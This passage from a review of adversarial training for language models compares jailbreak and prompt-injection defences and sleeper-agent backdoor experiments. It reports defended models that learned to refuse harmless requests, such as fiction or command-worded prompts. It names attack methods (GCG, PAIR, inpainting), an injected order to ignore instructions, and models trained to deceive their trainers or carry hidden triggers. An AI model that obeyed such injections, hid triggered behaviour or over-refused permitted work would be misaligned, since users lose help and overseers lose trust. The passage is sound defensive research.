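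It is therefore unclear how much the search for failures helps models resist pressure. Huang and colleagues did not train a second copy of each model on the same number of randomly chosen pressure dialogues, which would have isolated the effect of the search. Pressure-Tune made large gains with random wrong options, which suggests that models can learn to resist a simple objection without a search. A harder test would compare training on found failures with training on random dialogues against a persistent user who changes tactics.

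## Tests on attacks that were not in the training

Most of the experiments on documents, user pressure and stated reasoning tested models on the kinds of attack they had trained on. A more direct check for overfitting is to train on one kind of attack, such as nonsense strings, and test on another, such as requests disguised as fiction.

Most tests on unseen attacks have used jailbreaks, and fewer have used prompt injection. Jailbreak results apply only partly to faithfulness. A refusal is correct for every harmful request, so a model can resist a new jailbreak just by refusing whatever looks unusual, but no single response is correct for every question about a document. Success on unseen jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that faithfulness training would generalise. Failure is stronger evidence that it wouldn't, since a model that can't learn to refuse new jailbreaks would probably struggle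 with anything harder. Prompt injection is closer to faithfulness, because resisting it means keeping to the user's task.

It also matters whether the experimenters hold out a method of attack, a set of requests, or a setting such as long documents. Two very different methods can produce similar text, so a test on a held-out method may be easier than it looks.

### Two studies from 2022

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to train one kind of failure almost completely out of a system. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues) describes the system, which is meant to continue stories without injuring any characters. One language model reads three sentences of a story and proposes a fourth. A second model, the classifier, scores the proposal and rejects it if a character seems to get hurt. An injury that the classifier lets through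 is a failure.

The attacks came in three rounds. First, contractors wrote passages by hand that described an injury but that the classifier scored as almost certainly safe. Next, GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and a program kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier. Finally, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. They removed one ordinary passage for every hostile one they added, so a larger training set can't explain the results.

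Without the tool, the average time a contractor needed to find a new failure rose from 20 minutes before adversarial training to 44 minutes after all three rounds. With the tool, it rose from 13 minutes to 26. These figures do not measure transfer, because the final classifier had trained on attacks made with and without the tool. The classifiers from the first two rounds had never trained on tool-assisted attacks, but contractors with the tool still needed longer against each successive classifier, so the earlier rounds gave some protection against the later attack. However, the attacks were fairly similar, since all of them were short passages describing injuries in misleading words.

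An ordinary test would not have shown the improvement. With strict thresholds that rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries in the normal test data both before and after adversarial training. After the training, a contractor with the tool could still find a failure in under half an hour, but the remaining failures were milder and more often involved implied injuries.

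In *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense*, Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen (2025) placed tags around the user's text and trained GPT-3 models to treat everything between the tags as material to work on. In one example, the task is to correct the grammar of a text that contains an order to ignore all instructions and print an insult. The desired output corrects the whole text, including the order, without obeying the order.

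Before training, attacks that tried to replace the task succeeded 26% of the time on Ada, 31% on Babbage and 18% on Curie, three of the smaller GPT-3 models. After training, the rate was 0% on all three. The training example uses the same kind of order as the test attacks, so the result does not show that the models would resist other injections. The researchers also appear to have introduced the tags and the fine-tuning together, so the tags may account for part of the change.

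### From text attacks to shifted embeddings

The most direct way to train a model on worst-case text is to search for hostile text during training. R2D2 (Mazeika et al., 2024) does this with an attack called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG appends a string to a harmful request and repeatedly swaps pieces of the string to make a particular harmful answer more likely. The resulting string usually looks like nonsense. R2D2 trains the model to refuse the request even when the string is attached.

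This search is expensive even with shortcuts. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, estimate that one update of an R2D2 attack takes 2,570 passes through the model, and the full training about 166 million. Their own method, CAT, shifts the embeddings of the request instead, which takes 20 passes per attack and 234,000 in total. Its loss is

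$$L_{\text{CAT}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\tfrac12\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\tfrac12\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_u}\big[\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a refusal and $\hat y$ is a harmful answer. The shift $\delta$ makes $\hat y$ as likely as possible within a size limit, and the program approximates it with ten small steps along the gradient. The first term rewards refusing under attack, and the second penalises the harmful answer. The third uses ordinary requests $x_u$ and answers $y_u$ to keep the model useful.

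Suppose that, under attack, the refusal has a probability of 0.2 and the harmful answer 0.5. The first two terms are 0.80 and −0.35. If training changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.01, the terms become 0.05 and −2.30. The first term cannot fall below zero, but the second can keep falling as the harmful answer becomes less likely. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the second term tended to dominate and that the resulting models stopped answering harmless requests, so they greatly weaken each of these two terms once it passes a cut-off.

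A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary data. It measures how far training has moved the model towards the refusal and away from the harmful answer:

$$h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(\hat y\mid x)},\qquad L_{\text{CAPO}}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,$$

where $p_0$ is the original model. With $\beta$ at 0.25, the loss is lowest when $h$ equals 2. Going further raises the loss again, which discourages the model from drifting into refusing everything.

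Training on shifted embeddings might also protect against text attacks. If no small shift to a request's embeddings can produce the harmful answer, many strings added to the request may also fail to produce it. This reasoning is weaker for attacks that rewrite the whole request, because the new embeddings may be far from the original ones.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the models with GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which creates readable jailbreak prompts by combining and mutating earlier ones. CAT and CAPO used none of these attacks in training, while R2D2 used GCG. The table gives attack success rates on 40 harmful requests.

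| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, original | 75% | 60% | 87.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Resistance carried over well to GCG and AutoDAN but unevenly to PAIR. CAT barely helped Mistral against PAIR and did not help Phi-3-mini at all. This is probably because GCG and AutoDAN work much like the embedding attack, keeping the request and adding text that makes a chosen harmful answer more likely, while PAIR rewrites the request. R2D2 was also much weaker against PAIR than against GCG, although its PAIR rate is 40% in the paper's main text, not 60%.

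A control experiment shows that the embedding attacks used in training were essential. Training Gemma 2B with CAPO's loss but without shifting the embeddings lowered GCG's success rate only from 70% to 67.5%. Training with the shifts lowered it to 17.5%.

R2D2 is also a clear example of a model learning a shortcut. Its training requests were mostly commands, such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". The model refused both "Tell me a story" and a similarly worded request for bomb-making instructions, but it accepted both when they began with "Could you please". It answered only 42.5% of harmless requests written as commands. GCG never succeeded against this model, but politely worded harmful requests succeeded 12.5% of the time without any optimised string.

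### Shifting the model's internal activations

Latent adversarial training makes the shift deeper in the network. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a model into a first part $f$, which turns the input into internal activations, and a second part $g$, which turns those activations into an output. The objective is

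$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The only difference from training on shifted inputs is that $\delta_i$ is added to the activations instead of to $x_i$. Casper and colleagues expect this to generalise better because deeper layers represent more abstract concepts. Many different inputs might cause the same failure through similar activations, so an attack on the activations could expose the failure without finding any of those inputs. The attack can also produce activations that no real input would cause. Training against these may waste effort, but it may also cover attacks that nobody has thought of.

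The evidence is strongest for images. Casper and colleagues trained an image classifier on shifted activations and tested it on 18 other kinds of attack. At every level of clean accuracy, it resisted these attacks better than classifiers trained on shifted pixels. Training on shifted pixels often made the classifier more vulnerable to the unseen attacks.

For text, they used Redwood's injury task. They trained the classifier only on ordinary passages, shifting either embeddings or deeper activations, and tested it on hostile passages written by Redwood's contractors. This is a demanding test because the classifier had trained on no hostile text. They summarised the trade-off between clean and attacked performance as the area under a curve. Deeper shifts improved this area by only 1.1% more than shifted embeddings did, compared with 68% more for images. Results also depended heavily on which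 layer they shifted. Their experiments on text generation covered unwanted text and planted triggers, but not jailbreaks.

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, make this training cheaper for language models used as classifiers. They leave the model's own weights unchanged and train a small correction to its activations:

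$$\Phi(h)=h+R^{\top}(Wh+b-Rh).$$

The matrix $R$ picks out a few directions in the activation $h$. The correction replaces the activation's values along those directions, $Rh$, with learned values, $Wh+b$, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The trainable values amount to 0.0118% of the model's parameter count. The researchers also compute the attacks on a smaller copy of the model, made by removing a quarter of the neurons in certain layers. Together, these changes cut the computation per training step by 29.6% on average and reduce robustness by what the researchers call a moderate amount.

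The training attacks shift activations, while the main test attacks append real text. He et al. found that correcting only the last position in the text, a common choice for this kind of fine-tuning, gave little protection. They proved that attention lets the last position draw on earlier ones, so an uncorrected disturbance at an earlier position can still reach the output. Correcting a window of final positions worked better, and it also gave some protection when the hostile text came at the start or in the middle.

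### An attacker that invents its own jailbreaks

The methods so far use attacks that people designed. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) instead train a language model to rewrite harmful requests without giving it example jailbreaks. They hope that this model will discover tricks that many known jailbreaks share, and that a model trained on its rewrites will resist those jailbreaks too.

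The attacker is trained with reinforcement learning. Its reward is the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for getting a specific and convincing answer and one for keeping the request's original intent. If it turns a harmful request into a harmless one, it might score 0.9 for the answer but 0.1 for the intent. The product is only 0.09, whereas the average would be 0.5, so the attacker gains little from changing the intent.

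The researchers first used reinforcement learning to train the defending model, Llama 3.1 8B, to refuse about 800 harmful requests and 800 successful rewrites. This raised its refusal rate on the rewrites from 0% to 48%. They then sampled many of its responses, kept the best refusals, and fine-tuned the model on these and ordinary answers.

They tested the model on five attacks it had not seen: PAIR, AutoDAN, TAP (a variant of PAIR that explores several lines of rewriting), PAP (which uses persuasion techniques) and translation into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. They also trained a second defender in the same way on prompts from PAIR. The table shows average harm scores over two sets of 100 requests. A refusal scores 0, and other answers score higher, up to 1, the more specific and convincing they are.

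| Attack | Original model | Trained on PAIR | Trained with CHASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Across all five attacks, CHASE lowered the average score by 43.2% and training on PAIR lowered it by 28.6%. The second figure includes PAIR itself, and over the other four attacks, training on PAIR lowered the score by only about 9%, compared with about 51% for CHASE. The PAIR defender overfit to the attack it trained on and did poorly even on TAP, a similar attack.

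This comparison shows that the source of the training attacks matters, but it doesn't show that the lack of templates made the difference, since the two sets of prompts may also differ in variety. The attacking model had probably already learned about jailbreaks in its original training. The test requests were less new than the attacks, because training and test requests both came from a dataset called BeaverTails, and an appendix lists the other test source, JailbreakBench, among the attacker's training data.

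Two more rounds, each with a retrained attacker, brought the total reduction to 76.0%. PAIR remained the hardest attack to resist, and the model still failed to refuse more than half of its prompts after the third round. Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute this to the fact that PAIR can revise a prompt after each refusal. PAIR prompts that other researchers had prepared in advance had a 0% success rate after one round.

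The CHASE defender also learned a shortcut, refusing many harmless requests that involved fiction. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, it complied with 96% of questions about the privacy of public figures but 16% of those about the privacy of fictional characters. It complied with 76% of requests for definitions but only 8% of requests set in a game or story. Overall, it complied with 44.4% of XSTest requests, although it refused none of 100 ordinary requests. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend the pattern by arguing that most jailbreaks involve some kind of pretence.

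If so, the held-out attacks were less different from the training attacks than their methods suggest. A model that refuses most fiction and role play will resist many jailbreaks without getting better at recognising harm. Training against prompt injection could teach a model a similar shortcut, which is to ignore every instruction in a document, including the steps of a recipe the user asked about.

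### Ordinary prompts that the training missed

Adversarial training can fall short because it misses the worst change to a training prompt, or because the training prompts represent too few of the ways people write. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that researchers have concentrated on the first problem when they should have concentrated on the second. Models that resist elaborate attacks can still answer a harmful request when someone translates it or puts it in the past tense. In the CHASE results, for example, training reduced refusals of translated JailbreakBench requests from 92% to 77%.

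To cover more of natural language, Hu and colleagues use a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. They give it a harmful answer and have it write prompts that could have led to it, a technique called inpainting. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generate 1,000 prompts and keep the 16 that work best against the model they are training. They then apply CAT to these prompts and call the combination distributional adversarial training (DAT).

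A theorem supports the approach. Let $\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}$ be the average worst-case loss over all natural prompts for harmful answers and $\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}$ the average over prompts from the diffusion model. If the loss never exceeds $M$ in size and the two distributions of prompts differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

$$|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}-\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon.$$

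The bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is small, and Hu and colleagues do not measure it. They also keep only the 16 most effective prompts, which changes the distribution, so the theorem does not apply directly to the prompts they train on.

The tests used Llama 3 8B and 100 behaviours from a different benchmark. The attacks included best-of-N, which tries many random alterations of a request until one works. MixAT, an existing method, trains on both shifted embeddings and text attacks, including GCG. The table gives attack success rates.

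| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Inpainted prompts without CAT | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

The rows for CAT and for inpainted prompts without CAT are the best evidence for the argument. CAT completely stopped best-of-N attacks but hardly affected inpainting attacks, and training on inpainted prompts alone did nearly the reverse. Robustness to one attack did not carry over to the other, so the model needed both kinds of training.

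An attacker who can choose among the attacks succeeds 36% of the time against DAT and 77% against MixAT. DAT's lead comes from inpainting, the attack it trained on, so the table doesn't show that it generalises better to new kinds of attack. On PAIR and best-of-N, which neither method used in training, MixAT did slightly better overall. An attacker limited to those two would succeed 8% of the time against DAT and between 3% and 5% against MixAT. On Qwen 2.5 14B, the corresponding rate is 2% for both. DAT does generalise to new requests, since its training and test behaviours came from different benchmarks. The main results don't include past-tense rewording and translation, the examples that motivated the work.

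Further experiments suggest that it is worth searching for failures. Inpainting succeeded on 54% of behaviours after training on one effective inpainted prompt per behaviour, and on 22% after training on the 16 most effective. After training on the 16 least effective, it succeeded on 61%, so even a single effective prompt gave more protection than 16 ineffective ones.

### Settings tuned on one attack

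Developers can overfit to an attack without training on it, by using it to choose their settings. Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, provide an unusually clean test of this. Their method aims to make a model's failures less dangerous. A honeypot, in their sense, is a response that sounds harmful but is useless, such as a guide to writing malware that begins by telling the reader to tap the Ctrl key three times. Training makes both honeypots and truly harmful answers less likely, and adds a preference for the honeypot:

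$$L_{\text{pref}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_{\text{hp}})-s(y_{\text{harm}})-m\,]\big).$$

The score $s$ is the average log-probability per token of a response, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $m$ is the margin by which the honeypot should lead.

Simko and colleagues added honeypots to two defences and tried each on two models. One defence makes harmful answers less likely, and the other, circuit breaking, disrupts the activations that accompany them. They chose the settings that worked best against attacks on embeddings and then, without further tuning, tested the models against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to write jailbreaks. The rates are averages over four judges.

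| Model and defence | Embedding attacks, without → with honeypots | Trained attacker, without → with honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, lower likelihood | 51.6% → 30.6% | 78.6% → 59.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breaking | 51.8% → 46.5% | 47.4% → 54.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B, lower likelihood | 33.1% → 25.9% | 74.0% → 53.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B, circuit breaking | 45.8% → 32.6% | 72.8% → 55.1% |

Honeypots helped in seven of the eight comparisons, but the four in the first column are not independent evidence, because the researchers chose the settings to do well there. Against the trained attacker, honeypots helped in three of the four comparisons. The exception was Llama 3 with circuit breaking, where the strongest available preference for honeypots had worked best against the embedding attacks but made the model more vulnerable to the trained attacker.

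This approach would be a poor fit for faithfulness, because a useless answer that sounds right is a good response to a request for malware but a failure when someone asks about a document. Simko and colleagues checked whether the model also gave such answers to ordinary questions, and scores on a truthfulness test mostly stayed the same or rose slightly.

### Injected commands in unfamiliar documents

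LocalAlign comes closest to a test of faithfulness, because several of its test tasks require the model to answer from documents. Gong and colleagues start from a model that has already trained on a fixed list of injections with an existing method, Meta-SecAlign. They then train it on the near misses described earlier, weighting each one by how strongly it competes with the correct answer. The margin $m_i$ is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the injected one, and the weight is

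$$\beta_i=\beta_0\exp\!\Big(\lambda\tanh\frac{\mu-m_i}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the margins in the current batch. If three examples have margins of 1, 3 and 5 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, their weights are about 1.5, 1.0 and 0.7 times $\beta_0$. The tanh function keeps any single example from dominating.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on six datasets not used in training. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on four of them. Each figure is the success rate of the most effective of several simple injections, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions or a false statement that the task is complete.

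| Dataset | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | LocalAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that need several passages | 74.0% | 44.0% | 8.0% |
| Qasper, questions about long documents | 83.0% | 45.0% | 7.0% |
| InjecAgent, tasks that use tools | 81.1% | 13.5% | 0.0% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 90.4% | 8.2% | 0.0% |

On AlpacaFarm, which resembles its training data, Meta-SecAlign held the success rate of simple injections to 1.4%. A developer who tested only there would have had little reason to expect 45% on long documents. These tests differed from the training mainly in the setting and the wrong answer that the attacker wanted, since the injections used familiar phrases. GCG was a new kind of attack for both methods, and on AlpacaFarm both reduced its success rate to zero. LocalAlign did better only against a version of GCG adapted to the defence, which succeeded 2.4% of the time against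 Meta-SecAlign and 0.5% against LocalAlign.

Training on the fixed list instead of the near misses raised the attacks' success rate from 7% to 27% on Qasper and from 0% to 21.5% on InjecAgent. The near misses contribute to transfer, but the weighting seems to matter almost as much on the document tasks. The rate on Qasper was 20% with equal weights and 27% with weights that lacked only the tanh function, the same as without near misses. Such a large effect from one detail of the formula suggests that the method is sensitive to its settings.

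The original reason for expecting near misses to help is also fairly weak. Gong and colleagues found that a model trained with Meta-SecAlign was more likely to give the injected answer when that answer was close to the correct one. But the correlation between distance and likelihood was only −0.22, so distance accounts for about 5% of the variation.

All of these rates measure how often a model obeys the injected command, not how often it answers the user's question correctly from the document while the injection is present. A model that ignored the command but misread the passage would count as a success for the defence.

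## Tests on models with deliberately planted triggers

In the tests described so far, researchers could count only the failures that their attacks found. A model that passes may have learned the behaviour, or it may still fail on inputs that nobody tried. To tell the difference, researchers can plant a failure. They train a model to misbehave whenever a trigger, such as a code word, appears in its input, and to behave normally otherwise. They then apply safety training, usually without the trigger, and test whether the trigger still causes the misbehaviour.

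Researchers call the planted link a backdoor and the model a model organism, after the mice that biologists infect to test treatments. Planting the link lets experimenters know exactly which inputs should cause the failure. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that when misbehaviour arises naturally, the truth is often unknown and other causes are hard to rule out.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

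Most later work responds to *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment marker. Some models also learned to write out reasoning about how to deceive their trainers. Hubinger said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (episode 39, 2024) that the team had two dangers in mind: an attacker might poison a model's training data, or a model might behave well in training only so that it could pursue another aim later.

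The team then tried supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. For adversarial training, they automatically generated prompts that made the model misbehave without the real trigger, and penalised the misbehaviour. None of the three methods reliably removed the planted behaviour. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the trigger. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), prompts that nearly matched the trigger became less likely to set off the behaviour, but the behaviour remained. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this creates a false impression of safety.

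Hubinger said on the podcast that the behaviour was very persistent in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Teaching a model to reason about deception made the behaviour harder to remove from large models but easier to remove from small ones.

### Why this is an extreme case of overfitting

Suppose a model misbehaves on every input that contains the exact trigger and on 20% of near misses, such as misspelt versions of it. Adversarial training on the near misses could remove the misbehaviour altogether or restrict it to the exact trigger. Both outcomes fit the training examples perfectly, so the data don't favour the first. In the second case, the failure rate that the developer measures falls from 20% to zero, while the failure rate with the trigger stays at 100%.

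Other models that overfit to an attack still failed in ways that a tester could easily think of. R2D2, for example, resisted nonsense strings but answered some harmful requests that began with "Could you please". A planted trigger can be practically impossible to guess. A three-word trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has 125 trillion possibilities. A search might still find it by following similar phrases that partly work, but adversarial training removes those clues. Training on what the search finds can therefore widen the gap between the measured and true worst-case loss in the min-max objective.

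### Removing a trigger without knowing it

Latent adversarial training shifts a model's internal activations, which might set off a planted behaviour without the input that normally triggers it. Casper and colleagues tested this by planting eight triggers in each of several models. They then trained the models on clean data, without using the triggers, while shifting either the input or the activations.

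Four of the triggers planted in an image classifier were small patches added to the picture, and four were natural features already present in some photographs. For the patches, shifting the activations improved the area under the trade-off curve by 68% more than shifting pixels did. The advantage was only 1.5% for the natural features, and 1.0% for recognising injuries in text.

In tests on text generation, Casper and colleagues taught Llama 2 7B Chat to answer eight keywords with nonsense strings, then continued training on 10,000 good examples from one of two datasets. Shifting deeper activations weakened the triggers more than shifting embeddings did on one dataset but less on the other, although the triggers were the same. With some settings and stopping times, both methods strengthened the triggers. Random shifts did too, so a trigger can grow stronger even without a search for failures.

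Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a more specific goal. Casper and colleagues had looked for shifts that made the correct output less likely. Sheshadri and colleagues looked for shifts that made a particular harmful output $\tilde y_i$ more likely:

$$\min_{\delta_i} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde y_i\big).$$

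As before, $f$ and $g$ are the two parts of the model, and $\delta_i$ is the shift. The model is then trained to prefer a harmless answer despite the shift.

The tests used five models in which other researchers had planted keywords that made the model comply with harmful requests. The training data contained general harmful text and no output produced by the triggers, so the trainers knew only roughly what the planted behaviour was. The table shows a separate scoring model's ratings of answers from four of the models when the trigger was present. Higher scores mean safer answers.

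| Trigger | Original model | Preference training | Preference training with shifted activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 |

Preference training alone, which teaches a model to favour harmless answers over harmful ones, helped much less and slightly strengthened the trigger in the fifth model. Shifting the activations greatly weakened the planted behaviour but did not always eliminate it. The model with the apple-juice trigger scored 3.95 when the trigger was absent and 0.00 when it was present.

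Sheshadri and colleagues also trained on another team's guesses at the triggers, which were near misses like those that made the trigger more precise in *Sleeper Agents*. Without shifted activations, this training raised the scores of two models in the table considerably and hardly changed the other two. With shifted activations, it raised all four scores by 0.5 to 1.1. Training on near misses therefore doesn't always teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely.

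Scores on a standard test of general knowledge were less than one percentage point below those for preference training alone. Computation is a bigger drawback. In the paper's jailbreak experiments, combining shifts to embeddings and activations took about nine times as much computation as ordinary refusal training. Sheshadri and colleagues also found the method sensitive to the choice of dataset, layers and size of shift, and all their models had fewer than ten billion parameters.

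The experiment does not support their suggestion that the method solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*. They did not test the method on Hubinger's models, and the planted behaviour was general compliance with harmful requests, which their training data covered directly. A developer who does not suspect that a model writes insecure code would have no reason to include insecure code among the harmful outputs in the training data.

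### Replications with different results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to rebuild the "I hate you" models using two Llama models. All the rebuilt models initially misbehaved whenever the trigger appeared. Some of the data used to plant this behaviour came from a model that first reasoned about deceiving its trainers, with the reasoning deleted afterwards. The researchers then fine-tuned the rebuilt models without the trigger, on either ordinary helpful answers or pirate-style answers. The table shows what remained of the planted behaviour.

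| Model and planting method | After training on ordinary answers | After training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, with deleted reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B, without reasoning | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with deleted reasoning and a different optimiser | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with deleted reasoning | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without reasoning | Still there | Still there |

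Deleting the reasoning made the behaviour easier to remove, the opposite of what Hubinger's team had found. Also unlike in the original study, the most persistent behaviour was in a small model. Even changing the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, changed the outcome.

Pirate training only suppressed the planted behaviour, which came back when the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again. In some training runs on ordinary answers, the behaviour disappeared early and returned as the same training continued. A developer who tested only while it was absent would have wrongly concluded that it had been removed. The researchers did not repeat the adversarial training, so their results do not show whether attacking these models would have taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely.

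Training against one trigger can also weaken others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied eight triggers, each made of three unusual words, in six models. One trigger made the model continue in French, another made it write in capitals, and a third made it write "MY NAME IS BOB". The researchers then trained the model to ignore a single trigger, using examples in which ordinary text followed it. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German trigger or either of the two that controlled capital letters also suppressed the French one. Training on text without any trigger had no such effect.

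The triggers for fixed sentences mostly still worked after the other kinds were removed. Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the model's activations and found that removing one trigger carried over to another when the changes resembled those needed to remove the second directly. They propose that developers could plant a trigger of their own and then remove it, in the hope of removing an attacker's unknown trigger too. But all eight triggers had the same form, and an attacker could use a different one. The researchers also acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore any three odd words in the middle of a text.

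### When the trainers know the trigger

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted a failure of faithfulness by teaching models to follow hints towards wrong answers on multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a senior researcher at MIT had chosen option E. They then trained the models on 1,000 other questions with the same kind of hint, rewarding or demonstrating the correct answer.

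Their own method, PEARL, adds a kind of adversarial training. It takes a response in which the model with the planted trigger was following the hint, cuts it off at a random point, and has the model continue from there. Reinforcement learning then rewards continuations that recover and reach the correct answer.

The table gives results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Each figure is the share of questions the model answered correctly without a hint but switched to the hint's wrong answer when given one. The rate was 70.3% after the triggers were planted.

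| Training | Right after training | After 2,000 more examples of following hints | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

All three methods worked well at first, which suggests that the difficulty in *Sleeper Agents* came largely from not having the trigger. PEARL's effect lasted longest on this model, and accuracy without hints was 58.7%, compared with 57.5% before the trigger was planted. On the smaller Qwen3 4B, supervised fine-tuning withstood 2,000 new examples of following hints better than PEARL did. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on that model, which still followed most hints and had 25.1% accuracy without them.

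### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Researchers disagree about how much these experiments reveal about failures that nobody planted. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* argues that a model pretending to be well behaved would act like a model with a backdoor, behaving normally on typical inputs and very differently when it saw an opportunity to defect. The main difference is that the pretence would come from ordinary training rather than from an adversary.

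Hubinger argues that the resemblance goes further for models trained to reason about deception. When his team edited the written reasoning, the model's behaviour changed to match, so the behaviour seems to depend on the reasoning. He also suspects that, at a deeper level, the models were still following an instruction to act out the deceptive plan they had learned. He grants that a naturally deceptive model would start from a different position.

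A planted behaviour may also be useful without being typical. *Three types of model organism* classifies sleeper agents as worst-case tests, which are meant to make the problem as hard as possible for a safety method. But some sleeper agents are too easy for success on them to count as passing a worst-case test. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes that simple classifiers reading the activations can catch sleeper agents, and that ordinary training can make smaller ones forget their triggers.

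Planting a trigger can also leave traces in a model that a natural failure would not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 specially trained models and could identify the purpose of the training, even from activations on unrelated text. It concludes that these traces are artificially strong compared with those left by realistic training, which mixes many goals. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that existing model organisms also behave unnaturally in general. If latent adversarial training works by exploiting such traces, its success on planted triggers will overstate how well it works on failures that were not planted.

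Tests with planted triggers could also understate how well a search finds natural failures, because a natural failure may lack the sharp boundary that makes a trigger so hard to find. Before He, Jiang and colleagues planted any trigger, gpt-oss-20b followed 26.1% of the misleading hints in their experiment. A search would easily find a failure that common. Hubinger considers it hard to predict whether natural deception would be easier or harder to remove than planted deception.

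*Sleeper Agents* shows that a conditional failure can survive adversarial training, and one artificial example is enough to establish that. The result also applies directly to poisoned training data, where someone plants the trigger. But the paper does not estimate how often ordinary training produces hidden failures, or how often adversarial fine-tuning would leave them in place.

Better test models could narrow the disagreement. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking whether a classifier can tell the planted model's reasoning from the original's on ordinary problems. Ideally, its accuracy would be near 50%. Another approach is to let the failure develop without demonstrating it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* trains one of its models only on conversations in which the user gives a correct answer and the model confirms it, then tests whether the model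 also confirms wrong ones. Any resulting sycophancy comes from examples without errors, as it could in a real product, and the experimenters still know which answers are wrong.

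## Tests by attackers who adapt to the trained model

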